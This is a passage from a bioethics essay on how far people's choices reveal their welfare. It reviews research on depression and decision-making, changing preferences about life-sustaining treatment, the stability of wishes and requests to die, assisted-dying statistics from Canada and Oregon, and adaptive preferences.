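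### Risk and delay

There is less evidence about how depression affects risk-taking. Halahakoon and colleagues describe a gambling task in which depressed people placed smaller bets than healthy people, even when they were likely to win. They might have feared losing, or they might have cared less about winning. Valton and colleagues say that research has not found depressed people less willing to take risks, but the study they cite concerned pathological anxiety. It would be premature to assume that Ana refuses invitations because depression has made her cautious.

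Valton and colleagues report some evidence that people with current symptoms are more averse to waiting for a reward, but Park and colleagues found no link between low motivation and impatience in their small sample. If the aversion is real, it matters most for choices that take effort now and bring benefits later, such as starting therapy or keeping up a friendship. Ana might correctly judge that this Friday will be tiring but give too little weight to the fact that her friends will keep inviting her if she comes.

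### Learning from a good evening

A hedonist has reason to trust Ana's refusal because she remembers how these dinners feel. That reason is weaker if depression prevents her from learning from them. In a common model of learning, a person revises her expectation after each experience by the rule

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation),

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose Ana expects an evening to be worth 2 out of 10, and it turns out to be worth 8. With a learning rate of 0.5 she will expect 5 next time, but with a rate of 0.1 she will expect only 2.6. After five such evenings the first Ana expects 7.8 and the second still only 4.5. The second Ana may keep refusing dinners that she has enjoyed every time.

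Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, asked 69 depressed people and 32 people without depression to learn by trial and error which of two symbols more often gave the larger reward. Depressed participants with more anhedonia learned more slowly, but this link disappeared when the researchers included the people without depression. The diagnosis itself made no detectable difference. Twenty-eight of the depressed participants then completed 12 weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy. The more their symptoms improved, the more their rate of learning from rewards rose, though the statistical evidence only just met the researchers' threshold.

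Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, ran a similar task with 155 people aged 16 to 25, using photographs of puppies as the high reward and adult dogs as the low one. Participants with more anhedonia affecting enjoyment itself were worse at learning which shape led to puppies and which required fewer key presses. In the fitted model, they also chose more randomly. Randomness makes both acceptances and refusals weaker evidence of welfare, whereas a low acceptance bias weakens refusals as evidence but strengthens acceptances.

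Researchers still disagree about learning rates. Sahni and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which Pike and Robinson pooled published estimates and found no difference between healthy people and patients with depression or anxiety. When Pike and Robinson re-estimated the rates by simulation, the patients learned slightly more slowly from rewards and faster from punishments. If that is right, one awkward dinner might affect Ana's expectations more than several pleasant ones. *From movement to motivation* (Hird, Slanina-Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that only a minority of studies linking anhedonia to abnormal responses to reward have shown that the link remains after controlling for the overall severity of depression.

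### Expected and experienced pleasure

Anhedonia covers both a loss of interest and a loss of pleasure, and a person can have one without the other. Valton and colleagues conclude from earlier research, including studies of sweet tastes and of reactions to everyday events, that depressed people's pleasure in the moment is relatively preserved. Depressed people may therefore refuse things they would enjoy.

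Preserved pleasure is a reason to start by assuming that the dinner is less likely to be bad for Ana than her loss of interest suggests. It may also explain why some therapists ask depressed patients to schedule activities and follow the plan whatever their mood. Valton and colleagues suggest this scheduling might help by raising the acceptance bias.

However, participants in the puppy study who had more depressive symptoms said they liked the puppy pictures less. The correlation was only −0.19, so symptoms accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in liking. Participants also gave these ratings before the task, and the ratings may mix expected with actual enjoyment. A larger problem is that people can enjoy sugar or a puppy without having to follow a conversation. If Ana can't concentrate at a crowded table, her pleasure in sweet things is weak evidence that she would enjoy the dinner.

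### Confidence and "depressive realism"

A person who doubts she will succeed could refuse things she wants and would enjoy. In *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression*, depressed patients performed about as well as healthy people on a visual task but were less confident in their answers. *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms* reports that depressed patients are commonly about twice as likely as healthy people to rate their performance as worse than chance.

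Ana's fear that her friends invite her out of pity resembles a belief tested in *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*. Participants with high depression scores expected other people to choose them as teammates less often. How often others actually chose them did not explain this pessimism, but the check involved only 66 people, so it could have missed a small difference in popularity.

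But some psychologists have argued that depressed people see themselves more accurately than others do. In the late 1970s Alloy and Abramson proposed that the depressed are "sadder but wiser", an idea now known as depressive realism. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment* describes a typical test. People choose whether to press a button, then see whether a green light comes on, which happens at random. Healthy people tend to think they control the light, while people in a depressed mood tend to realise they don't.

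If depression removes an optimistic bias, Ana's refusals might be better evidence than her healthy friends' acceptances. However, *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* offers another explanation for depressed people's apparent accuracy. They press the button less, so the light comes on less often just after they press, and fewer coincidences mislead them into thinking they control it. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* found that depressed patients judged their control more negatively in general, and that when they looked accurate, this was largely because they had applied the wrong rule to poorer information. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the effect does not replicate robustly.

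*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026) combined 130 articles covering 33,043 people. Overall, depressed mood was associated with slightly less accurate judgement, but the difference of 0.09 standard deviations is too small to help in assessing any one person. The direction of the difference depended on the task. Depressed people were more likely to be realistic when they judged their own control or performance and when the problem was complex, but distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression and in judgements about other people or ambiguous social information.

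Ana's belief about pity is partly about herself and partly a guess about her friends' motives from ambiguous signs. If her depression is severe, an observer has some reason to doubt the belief. If her mood is only low, the research gives little reason to trust her less than anyone else, and her friends could tell her why they asked.

### Life-sustaining treatment before and after recovery

Choices about points and puppy pictures may be poor guides to decisions that matter more. Several groups of doctors have asked older patients, before and after treatment for depression, whether they would want treatment to keep them alive. Someone can decline resuscitation without wanting to die sooner. If depression were causing the refusals, patients should want more life-sustaining treatment once they recover.

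*Views of elderly patients on cardiopulmonary resuscitation before and after treatment* (Eggar, Spencer and colleagues, 2002) reports the largest shift. Of 49 depressed patients at a specialist psychiatric hospital, 17 at first declined resuscitation. After they recovered, 16 of the 17 accepted it, and none of the 32 who had accepted it at the start changed their minds. If the patients had just been inconsistent, some should have switched from yes to no. The study did not follow a comparison group without depression, but the results fit a low acceptance bias, which would make most refusals disappear on recovery while acceptances lasted.

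Two American studies found that preferences changed much less. In *The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy*, Lee and Ganzini (1994) interviewed older veterans in hospital and followed up 34 depressed and 40 non-depressed patients within six months. The depression was mild to moderate, and preferences did not change significantly whether or not the depressed patients had recovered. However, the depressed patients' answers were less stable than those of the non-depressed patients, except on resuscitation.

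Ganzini, Lee and colleagues (1994), in *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences for life-sustaining medical therapy*, followed 43 psychiatric inpatients, 24 of whom were in remission when they left hospital. Most did not want more life-sustaining treatment after remission than before. But 11 of the 43 clearly did want more, and on admission these patients had been more severely depressed and more hopeless than the others, and more likely to overestimate the risks of treatment and underestimate its benefits.

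In both Eggar's and Ganzini's studies, most depressed patients gave much the same answer before and after treatment. Almost everyone who had refused resuscitation in Eggar's study changed their mind, but they made up only 33 percent of the sample. In Ganzini's study, 26 percent of patients clearly changed their answers. Depression doesn't always make people more likely to refuse treatment. MDedge, a medical news outlet, describes a study by Garrett and colleagues of more than 2,500 chronically ill patients over 65, in which the depressed patients wanted more treatment than the others.

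It is less clear whether this change is confined to severe depression. Hooper, Vaughan and colleagues (1996), in *Major depression and refusal of life-sustaining medical treatment in the elderly*, asked 22 Australian patients which of seven treatments they would accept in each of two imagined illnesses. Among the 18 whose depression improved, the average number of treatments accepted rose from 4.0 to 6.1 when the illness had a good prognosis. It rose from 2.3 to 3.4 when the prognosis was uncertain, but that increase was not statistically significant. Nine patients who recovered from moderate depression also wanted more treatment if the prognosis was good.

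Hooper and colleagues give several reasons why Ganzini might have missed such changes. Ganzini counted an increase only if a patient wanted at least three more of 14 possible treatments, and saw patients again after an average of 24.5 days, compared with 88.5 in Hooper's study. Ganzini's sample was also 81 percent men, while Hooper's was 82 percent women. These criticisms are reasonable, but nine patients are too few to show that moderate depression usually changes such preferences. A longer gap also leaves more time for something other than recovery to change a patient's mind.

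Both groups advise severely depressed patients to put off writing instructions about future treatment until doctors have treated the depression. Hooper and colleagues go further and say that doctors should not respect a severely depressed patient's refusal of life-sustaining treatment until they have tried to treat the depression, unless the patient made the decision before becoming ill. The evidence about changing preferences is not enough by itself to support this recommendation. A depressed patient may still have decision-making capacity, and on Groll's account her refusal would then bind the doctor even if she would probably accept treatment after recovering.

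The beliefs of Ganzini's patients are the most useful detail for judging what the refusal shows about the patient's welfare. A psychiatrist had rated their answers before treatment, so an observer could have noticed then that some of them were exaggerating the risks. A doctor can ask a patient what she thinks would happen if she accepted, and compare her answer with the medical facts.

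## How stable are wishes and requests to die?

Ganzini and colleagues asked depressed patients which life-sustaining treatments they would accept, often for illnesses the patients did not have. Some people who are already seriously ill go further and say they want to die sooner. Once such a person has died, nobody can find out whether her remaining months would have been worth living, so doctors and relatives have to judge beforehand how much her statement reveals about her welfare. A natural check is whether she still says it a week later. In the debate about assisted dying, opponents point to patients who changed their minds, and supporters point to patients who went on asking for years.

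### Thoughts, wishes, requests and acts

In 2016 an international group agreed to define the wish to hasten death as a reaction to suffering in someone who has a life-threatening or life-limiting illness and sees no way out except to die sooner (summarised in Borges, Hernández-Marrero and Martins Pereira, 2024, *A bioethical perspective on the meanings behind a wish to hasten death*). Accepting that death is near does not count, and neither does hoping for a natural death soon. Someone can have the wish without wanting a doctor to act on it.

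In *What a wish to die can mean*, Ohnsorge, Gudat and Rehmann-Sutter (2014) use interviews with terminally ill cancer patients in Switzerland to sort wishes to die into nine intentions, in three groups.

| Group | Intentions |
|---|---|
| Not considering hastening death | Looking forward to dying; hoping it happens more quickly; wanting to die |
| Considering hastening death | Only if certain things happen; now, but ruled out for moral or other reasons; now, as a real option |
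| Will to die | Asking explicitly; refusing life-sustaining treatment in order to die sooner; acting to bring death about |

A patient can hold several of these intentions at once and may also want to live. She may have a wish she has never put into words, which the review *Understanding death wishes in later life* calls latent.

Researchers usually measure the wish to die with the Schedule of Attitudes toward Hastened Death, a list of 20 true-or-false statements that gives a score from 0 to 20. Many treat a score of 8 or more as a high desire for death. *Beyond the surface*, a study of people with the progressive nerve disease ALS, added a separate question, "Could you currently imagine ending your life because of your disease?", because wanting to die is different from being ready to end one's life.

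According to *The state of transience, and its influence on the wish to die*, estimates of how many patients with advanced disease wish to die range from 11 to 55 percent for occasional wishes and from 8 to 17 percent for more persistent ones. *Prevalence of Ethical Issues in Patients with Advanced Cancer* counted a desire to hasten death only if the patient argued for it reflectively and repeatedly, and excluded desires voiced in a crisis or as a symptom of major depression. That definition is a reasonable way to find the patients who raise the hardest ethical questions, but a study that counts only repeated wishes will find that most wishes are stable.

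### Changes over weeks and months

In the 1990s, researchers interviewed 200 terminally ill inpatients about their desire for death. Of these, 44.5 percent sometimes wished that death would come soon, but only 17 patients (8.5 percent) had a serious and pervasive desire to die. This serious desire was more common in patients with more pain and less family support, but it was most strongly linked to depression. Ten of the 17 had a depressive syndrome (58.8 percent), compared with 14 of the other 183 (7.7 percent).

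In the same figures, 10 of the 24 depressed patients had a serious desire to die, compared with 7 of the 176 who were not depressed. The desire was about ten times as common among the depressed patients, but most of them did not have it. Seven of the 17 patients who did have it were not depressed, so it would be a mistake to treat every serious wish to die as a symptom of depression.

The researchers hoped to interview these patients again after two weeks but managed to see only six. The desire had weakened in four, and they concluded that many patients' desire to die is transient. This is weak evidence, because a desire can weaken without disappearing and because six patients are so few. Even if the six were a random sample, the true proportion whose desire weakened could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 96 percent. They probably weren't a random sample, since patients who die or become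 too ill within two weeks can't give a second interview.

For *Attitudes and desires related to euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide*, Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel (2000) interviewed 988 terminally ill patients living outside hospital in six parts of the United States. About 60 percent supported euthanasia or physician-assisted suicide in a hypothetical case, but only 10.6 percent were seriously considering it for themselves. When they interviewed patients again a few months later, half of those who were considering it had changed their minds, and almost as many others had begun to consider it.

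People often cite the half of patients who stopped considering an assisted death without mentioning those who started. If ten of 100 patients are considering it at the first interview, and five of them stop while five of the other 90 start, ten will still be considering it at the second interview, but only five will be the same people. Those who were considering it at first have a 50 percent chance of considering it the second time, compared with less than 6 percent for everybody else. A patient's earlier answer is therefore a poor guide to what she will want in a few months, but still much better than no information.

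Rosenfeld, Pessin and colleagues (2014), in *Does desire for hastened death change in terminally ill cancer patients?*, gave the 20-item questionnaire twice, two to four weeks apart, to 128 patients in a palliative care hospital. They grouped the patients by whether their desire for death stayed low, rose, fell or stayed high, and found that change was fairly common even in the last weeks of life. Among patients who started low, those who developed a strong desire for death differed from those who didn't in depression, hopelessness, distress from physical symptoms, spiritual well-being and history of mental health treatment. They had also started closer to the cut-off. None of these factors distinguished patients whose strong desire faded from those whose desire lasted.

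These results give a doctor some idea of which patients might develop a wish to die, but no way to tell which existing wishes will last. The study may have included too few patients with a strong desire for death to detect what distinguishes the wishes that last. The sample also excludes people who deteriorated quickly. The review *The association between social connectedness and euthanasia and assisted suicide* notes that the researchers had planned a third interview but merged it with the second because so many patients had become too ill to take part.

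### How much of the change is real?

A patient's answer about wanting an assisted death can change between interviews even if the wish itself does not. Suppose that 6 patients in 100 steadily want an assisted death and 94 steadily do not, but that at any interview 5 percent of each group give an answer that doesn't reflect their settled view. About ten patients will report the wish at the first interview. At the second, nearly half of those ten will seem to have changed their minds, and about as many others will seem to have developed the wish. Emanuel and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern of answers.

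Mistakes that frequent seem unlikely on such a serious question. They also would not easily explain why patients with breathlessness or depressive symptoms were more likely than others to begin considering an assisted death. (For depressive symptoms, the odds were about five times as high, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 23.) However, some of the out-of-character answers may be accurate reports of a wish that was not typical of the patient's month, because the researchers happened to ask on an unusually bad or good day.

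Regression to the mean creates a similar problem for any study that follows up only the patients with the strongest wishes. Some of them will have scored high partly because the researchers met them at a bad moment, and their scores will tend to fall whatever anyone does. If r is the correlation between patients' scores on two occasions, and the group's average stays the same, then the best simple forecast is

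second score = average + r × (first score − average).

Suppose the average on the 20-item questionnaire is 4 and r is 0.7. Patients who first score 9 will on average score 4 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.5 the second time. Since most studies use a cut-off of 8, many of these patients would seem to have lost their desire for death when their scores had only varied as they normally do. Patients who first score 14 will average 11 the second time, still well above the cut-off. A doctor should therefore expect a very high score to last longer than one just above the cut-off.

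Regression to the mean also makes unusually low scores rise. If wishes to die generally faded with time, far more patients would lose the wish than acquire it. In the American survey, about as many patients acquired the wish as lost it, which suggests instead that people fluctuate around their own typical levels, or that improvements in some patients offset deterioration in others.

To measure shorter fluctuations, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked cancer patients in a Canadian palliative care unit to mark their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. They calculated each patient's median and largest changes over intervals from 12 hours to 30 days. According to Carver's commentary of the same name, the median changes followed a stable pattern, but the largest changes varied widely even over very short intervals. The researchers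 took this to mean that will to live is highly unstable.

The largest change is a poor measure of stability because it grows with the number of ratings. For example, a patient's will to live might never change while her marks scatter around its true level with a standard deviation of 8 millimetres. Her typical change from one rating to the next would then be about 8 millimetres, but her largest change over two weeks would probably be about 25 millimetres, a quarter of the scale. The results fit patients whose will to live is fairly steady on most days but who lose much of it in a few bad hours, though random scatter probably accounts for some of the large swings.

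Will to live also varied with symptoms. Anxiety and depression predicted it best early in a patient's stay, and breathlessness predicted it best as death approached. This suggests the ratings reflect something real, but comparing patients with one another can't prove that a particular patient's will to live returns when her breathing eases. The study included 168 of the 585 people admitted to the unit. PsychiatryOnline reports that the researchers did not approach patients who were too weak, ill or confused, so the study is least informative about the people closest to death.

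### What people mean when they say it

A patient's stated wish to die and her reasons for it can change independently. To understand the reasons, Ohnsorge and colleagues held 116 interviews with 30 patients, their relatives and their care staff. Twenty-three of the patients had, or had recently had, some kind of wish to die. The researchers distinguished what patients thought had caused the wish, such as pain or loneliness, from what it meant to them and how it affected other people.

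They found nine meanings. A patient might want to

- let a natural process take its course;
- end severe suffering;
- escape a situation that seemed an affront;
- stop being a burden to others;
- keep control of her last days;
- end a life that had lost its value;
- pass on to another existence;
- set an example of how to die well; or
- avoid waiting for a death that was coming anyway.

These meanings provide different evidence about welfare. If a woman wants to die because of her pain, that is good evidence that her life is going badly, and a doctor may be able to improve it. One man said he was not suffering and still had a loving partner, but he had waited so long for death that he wanted it over. He would not hasten it, because his son had died by suicide and the family had suffered greatly. His wish is little evidence of how bad his days were. Patients who looked forward to another existence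 were making a claim about what follows death, which no medical examination can confirm or refute. When patients feel they are a burden, there is a separate question of how other people's expectations shape their choice.

Patients also used some statements to ask for help, start a conversation about dying, regain a sense of control or influence somebody else. A retired army officer with no relatives had asked his family doctor for help to die. After he entered a hospice, his request became hypothetical, but on every morning round he still said that he was nothing but a burden to society, and his doctor replied that he deserved care after serving it for so long. A questionnaire might have recorded a persistent wish to die, but the researchers thought he desperately needed the reassurance. To frighten his wife, another patient told her that he wanted to die, but he told everybody else that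 he wanted to live.

In almost every case where a wish to die had a function, it also had a meaning, so it would be a mistake to conclude that such wishes are usually cries for help. The researchers recommend exploring the meaning even when the function seems obvious. They interviewed only thirty patients, too few to establish how common each meaning is, and they excluded anyone with severe depression, so the typology may fit that group poorly.

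### Requests

Requests for assisted dying may be more stable than passing thoughts because they take more deliberation. The largest collection of cases comes from *Evolution of requests to hasten death among patients* (2010), a survey of palliative care teams in France, where euthanasia was illegal. In it, 342 teams described 783 requests, of which patients had made only 476, relatives or close friends 258, and nursing staff 49. The teams said that 37 percent of all the requests continued and 24 percent fluctuated, although specialists regularly followed up most of the patients.

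This is evidence against the view that good palliative care makes nearly every request disappear. Uncontrolled pain was rare, at 3.7 percent, and most requests came with no physical reason. But the figures do not measure how often patients change their minds, because almost two in five requests came from someone other than the patient. A daughter's persistent request may reflect how long she has watched her father suffer, and is at best indirect evidence of what he wants. Two thirds of the patients also died within a month, which left little time for anyone to reconsider.

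*Death wishes and explicit requests for euthanasia in a palliative care hospital* reports less persistence. Only 6 of 61 patients who had explicitly requested euthanasia in a French hospital repeated the request during their stay. But the paper notes that patients may still want euthanasia after a refusal and stop mentioning it. A patient who stops asking after hearing that the law forbids it has given no evidence that she changed her mind. The researchers suggest that requests might be more frequent and persistent where doctors can legally agree to them.

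In Canada, where assisted dying is legal, patients often request it without having reported a strong wish to hasten death. Ubeira Amaral and colleagues followed 317 patients with advanced cancer in Toronto (abstract in Traversa and Howell, 2025, *40th Annual CAPO Conference*). They used a version of the questionnaire on which a score of 3 or more counted as a high wish to hasten death. Patients who would consider an assisted death scored higher on average than those who wouldn't. But only 5 of the 35 patients who later requested one had scored high, as had 2 of the 12 who had died that way by the time of the report.

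The numbers are small, and some patients may have scored low at first and developed a strong wish later. The pattern is still plausible, because a person can arrange an assisted death without wanting to die now. One of Ohnsorge's patients had made all the arrangements with a right-to-die organisation, but he described his wish as "still hypothetical" and the arrangement as a reserve in case things became unbearable. The man who was tired of waiting wanted to die sooner but would never have made a request. A doctor who uses the questionnaire to decide whether a request is sincere could therefore misjudge both men. It would be equally wrong to approve a request on the assumption that anyone who makes one must have a settled desire to die.

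The question of stability is most pressing for younger people with psychiatric disorders, because they might otherwise live for decades. Dutch law allows a doctor to help such a patient die if the request is voluntary and well considered, the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and there is no reasonable alternative. In *Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People*, Schweren, Rasing and colleagues (2025) examined 397 applications that 353 people under 24 made to the national euthanasia centre between 2012 and mid-2021. Applicants withdrew or abandoned 47 percent of the applications, and the centre rejected 45 percent. Twelve applicants, or 3 percent, died with medical assistance.

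A 47 percent withdrawal rate does not by itself show that young people's requests are unstable. More than half of those who withdrew did so before completing the initial application, which required their full medical files, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from finding out why. Some may have felt better, started treatment or found that their circumstances had improved. Others may have been unable to cope with the paperwork, part of which depended on their doctors. The rate also excludes 47 applications still open when the study ended, which may have come from unusually persistent people. If none of them withdrew, the rate would fall to 42 percent.

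Applicants who withdrew had not necessarily recovered, and the researchers could not follow people after the centre closed their files. Seventeen applicants died by suicide while their applications were open. The researchers describe young applicants as being at extremely high risk and needing better suicide prevention, and they cite preliminary findings that wishes to die and poor well-being often persist after a refusal.

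*Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in patients suffering from psychiatric disorders* reports a survey of Dutch psychiatrists about 66 cases in which they had refused a patient's request for help to die. In about two thirds of the cases, the patient was still alive at the time of the survey. Ten patients had died by suicide, and two had received euthanasia from a specialist clinic. These deaths suggest that some psychiatric patients still want to die after a doctor refuses. They don't show that the refusals caused the suicides, or that the doctors should have agreed, since people who make such requests are already at high risk. The surviving patients may also have still wanted to die, so their survival doesn't show that the wish passed.

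### Does treating depression weaken the wish?

Depression is common among people with a serious wish to die, so treating it might weaken the wish. Breitbart, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of treatment for depression on desire for hastened death*, tested this with 372 patients with advanced AIDS. They interviewed the patients soon after admission to a palliative care facility and again in each of the next two months. They offered antidepressant treatment to those with a major depressive syndrome and interviewed them weekly. The desire for death fell dramatically in patients whose depression improved and changed little in those whose depression did not.

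It is less clear that the treatment was responsible. Patients who took antidepressants had the largest falls in desire for death, but their depression was not significantly more likely to improve. Every depressed patient was meant to receive treatment, so there was no randomly chosen untreated group. Better pain relief, company or a good nurse might have eased both the depression and the wish to die. The two measures also overlap. Psychiatrists use recurrent thoughts of death as one symptom in diagnosing depression, so someone who stops wanting to die will automatically look somewhat less depressed.

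Even so, if a patient's wish to die goes away when her depression lifts, it was probably poor evidence about how her life would go once she recovered, whatever caused the recovery. The change in these wishes also seems larger than the change Ganzini and colleagues found in preferences about life-sustaining treatment, which mostly stayed the same. A person may refuse a ventilator because of convictions she has held for decades, and there is no reason to expect those to change when her mood improves.

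Treating depression can help only those who have it. *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians’ aid in dying* examined 58 people, most of whom had cancer, and found that 15 met the criteria for depression and 43 did not. The true share may be higher, because only 28 percent of the eligible clients of an advocacy group agreed to take part, and severely depressed people may be less willing to do so.

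However, the review *Physician-assisted suicide* describes a Dutch study in which depressed cancer patients were four times as likely as others to ask for euthanasia. The researchers had expected patients who asked to be less depressed, because their requests seemed so well considered. The two studies' findings are compatible. If 8 percent of patients are depressed and they are four times as likely as the rest to ask, about 26 percent of those who ask will be depressed, the same share as among the 58. A doctor therefore has good reason to look for depression whenever someone asks to die, but should not be surprised to find none. A patient who reasons calmly and carefully may still be depressed. The review also reports that hopelessness can predict the wish to die more strongly than depression does, so a patient who isn't depressed may still have a bleak view of her future that is worth checking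 against the facts.

### Short-lived wishes and lasting ones

A passing wish to die may still be good evidence of how the person felt at the time. Suppose a patient wants to die at three in the morning because she can't breathe, but no longer wants to at ten, after a nurse has helped her. Her wish was strong evidence that the night was terrible and that she needed help. It was much weaker evidence about whether the next month would be worth living with her breathing under control. If nobody can relieve the breathlessness, she may want to die every night and be glad to be alive every morning. A researcher who interviewed her on two nights would then find a persistent wish to die, while one who interviewed her on two mornings would find none, though her suffering would be the same. Acute suicidal crises also raise the question of which of a person's conflicting views should count.

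Wishes can also change when a person's circumstances do. In *Still ready to give up on life?*, van Wijngaarden, Merzel and colleagues (2021) analysed 35 interviews held over several years with Dutch people aged 70 or older who wanted to die but had neither a life-threatening illness nor a psychiatric disorder. Some carried out their wish and some grew more determined, but in others the wish weakened or vanished, often after they had reconnected with other people. If loneliness was the cause, the wish may have been good evidence that the person's life was going badly, but not that it had to continue that way. In that case, the wish would also have returned if the person had lost those connections again.

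A wish that persists is not necessarily sound, because whatever distorts it may persist too. One long depression could explain a request that somebody repeats for a year, just as it could explain all five of Ana's refusals. In the AIDS study, the patients whose depression did not improve also had the most stable desire for death. Waiting periods are meant to screen out wishes that pass quickly, and they cannot screen out a distorted wish that lasts longer than the wait.

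A lasting wish to die may not rest on an error. The 12 young Dutch people who died with medical assistance had waited a median of 41 months after applying. They had received a median of 11.5 different psychiatric drugs, and all had tried several kinds of therapy. After so many failed attempts, it is less convincing to tell a patient that she will feel differently after treatment. Opponents of assisted dying for young psychiatric patients reply that a physically healthy person may live long enough to benefit from treatments that do not exist yet. Supporters answer that the patient has to endure the years in between, without any assurance that a treatment will come. To judge how likely such a patient is to recover, doctors would need to know what happened to similar people who withdrew their applications or were refused, and nobody has yet followed enough of them for long enough.

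## What does a choice show when it is made under pressure?

A choice made under pressure can be steady, well informed and well reasoned, and still mislead an observer about what is good for the chooser. Someone may threaten her, or exert undue influence by using her trust or dependence to steer her. She may lack acceptable options, even though nobody is pressing her. She may want to spare other people the burden of looking after her. Some sources of pressure, such as a controlling relative or an unsuitable flat, can outlast any waiting period.

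### Threats

Suppose dinner is worth 6 to Ana, an evening at home is worth 3, and dinner followed by days of her partner's sulking is worth 1. Staying in is the better of the two options the threat leaves her, but choosing it doesn't show that the evening at home is good, since she would also stay in if the evening were worth only 2.

The choice does show something about the threat. Ana gives up 3 points by staying in, so she must expect the sulking to be at least that bad for her. If she also misses her sister's wedding to avoid it, she must expect it to be much worse. The better the thing a person refuses under threat, the more she probably fears the consequences of accepting. An observer who didn't know about the threat would conclude instead that Ana cares little for her sister.

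### Undue influence

Undue influence can change how a person judges her options without changing the options themselves. Suppose Ana does whatever her doctor recommends. Her choice is then as good evidence of her welfare as the doctor's recommendation. If the doctor recommends a treatment to 90 percent of the patients it would help and 20 percent of those it would harm, Ana's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, even if she understands nothing about the treatment. If the doctor recommends it to everybody, the ratio is 1 and her acceptance provides no evidence. So influence doesn't always make a choice worse evidence of welfare. Its effect depends on whether the person exerting it knows what is good for the chooser and is trying to bring it about.

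When a doctor raises an option, it can be hard to tell whether the doctor is informing the patient or steering him. The Office of the Chief Coroner's *Navigating Vulnerability in Non-Reasonably Foreseeable Natural Deaths* (2024) reports an Ontario expert committee's review of assisted deaths among people who were not close to dying. One of them, Mr A, was in his 40s and had inflammatory bowel disease and a history of mental illness and substance misuse. He depended on his family for housing and money. A psychiatrist who was assessing him asked whether he knew about medical assistance in dying and explained it. Some committee members worried that a doctor's authority could sway someone so isolated, and a few thought that raising the subject could confirm a patient's impression that his life was not worth living. Members with expertise in psychiatry and assisted dying replied that such a conversation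 can be well timed if the doctor has considered the patient's suffering and past treatment.

The clinicians believed that Mr A had decision-making capacity, but a person can understand and reason about a choice that someone else has steered him towards.

### No acceptable options

The same committee reviewed the death of Ms B, a woman in her 50s with multiple chemical sensitivities. She had spent years looking for suitable housing. A tribunal awarded money to renovate her apartment, but the work did not relieve her symptoms enough, and one remaining option was to live in a small hypoallergenic space. Her housing left her isolated, which contributed greatly to her suffering and to her request for an assisted death.

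Her request is strong evidence that her life was going badly, and it suggests that she preferred death to the life she expected in that housing. It is much weaker evidence of whether she would have wanted to live in a home where she could breathe comfortably and see other people. The committee disagreed about this. Some members thought housing was central to the request, while others thought her condition and suffering would have persisted in better housing.

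### Wanting only what one can get

Someone who lacks an option for long enough may stop wanting it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such a preference adaptive because being unable to reach the grapes changed what the fox wanted without the fox noticing. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to value what one has.

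Amartya Sen argues that adaptation makes happiness and satisfied desires poor measures of welfare. People in lasting poverty may learn to enjoy small comforts and give up hope of anything more, so these measures will make them seem better off than they are. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural India, without reliable clean water, who felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

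Adaptation is harder to detect than a threat. If Ana's partner goes away for a month, her friends can see whether she starts coming to dinner. But she may still stay at home if years of her partner's sulking have taught her not to want to go. She may be right that she wouldn't enjoy this Friday's dinner, but her refusal is poor evidence about what she could come to enjoy after a few months of going out freely.

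However, people can easily call a preference adaptive just because they don't share it. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to this in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). When disabled people say they are content, onlookers may dismiss it as adaptation because they already assume that disability makes life worse, which is the point in dispute. This treats disabled people as unreliable witnesses to their own lives. It also makes the onlookers' view impossible to refute, because they count complaints as evidence for it and explain away contentment.

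This objection also matters for requests to die. The Office of the Chief Coroner describes an approach to care which affirms that disability "is not synonymous with suffering". If an observer dismisses a disabled woman's contentment but accepts her request to die without question, he learns nothing from her, because he trusts her only when she agrees with him.

Having few options therefore does not by itself show that a person's preference is adaptive. It would help to know whether she wanted other things before she lost access to them, and whether she changes her mind after trying them. Many people under pressure have not adapted their preferences at all. Ms B, for example, had spent years looking for somewhere better to live.

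### The wish not to be a burden

Official figures show how often people who died with medical assistance felt they were a burden. The table draws on Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025), which covers 16,499 deaths in 2024, and the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), which covers 400 deaths. Oregon's law applies only to people whose doctors expect them to die within six months. Patients could have more than one concern.

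| Concern | Canada, close to death | Canada, not close to death | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing meaningful or enjoyable activities | 95.1% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| Loss of dignity | 63.5% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Poor pain control, or fear of it | 55.9% | 59.8% | 37.0% |
| Being a burden | 48.4% | 50.3% | 39.8% |
| Isolation or loneliness | 21.9% | 44.7% | not listed |
| Cost of treatment | not listed | not listed | 6.0% |

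Over the whole period from 1998 to 2025, 45.7 percent of those who died under Oregon's law were concerned about being a burden.

Health Canada notes that clinicians almost never reported burden alone. It was the only source of suffering in fewer than five cases, and one of only two in 18. Among patients close to death, those who felt like a burden also had more sources of suffering on average, 6.8 compared with 5.1 for the others. But burden is itself one of the sources counted, and without it the difference shrinks from 1.7 to 0.7. More importantly, a list of concerns doesn't show which of them led to the request. A woman may have lived with pain and lost independence for years and ask to die only when her daughter gives up a job to nurse her. Her clinician would record burden as one concern among several, though she would not have asked without it.

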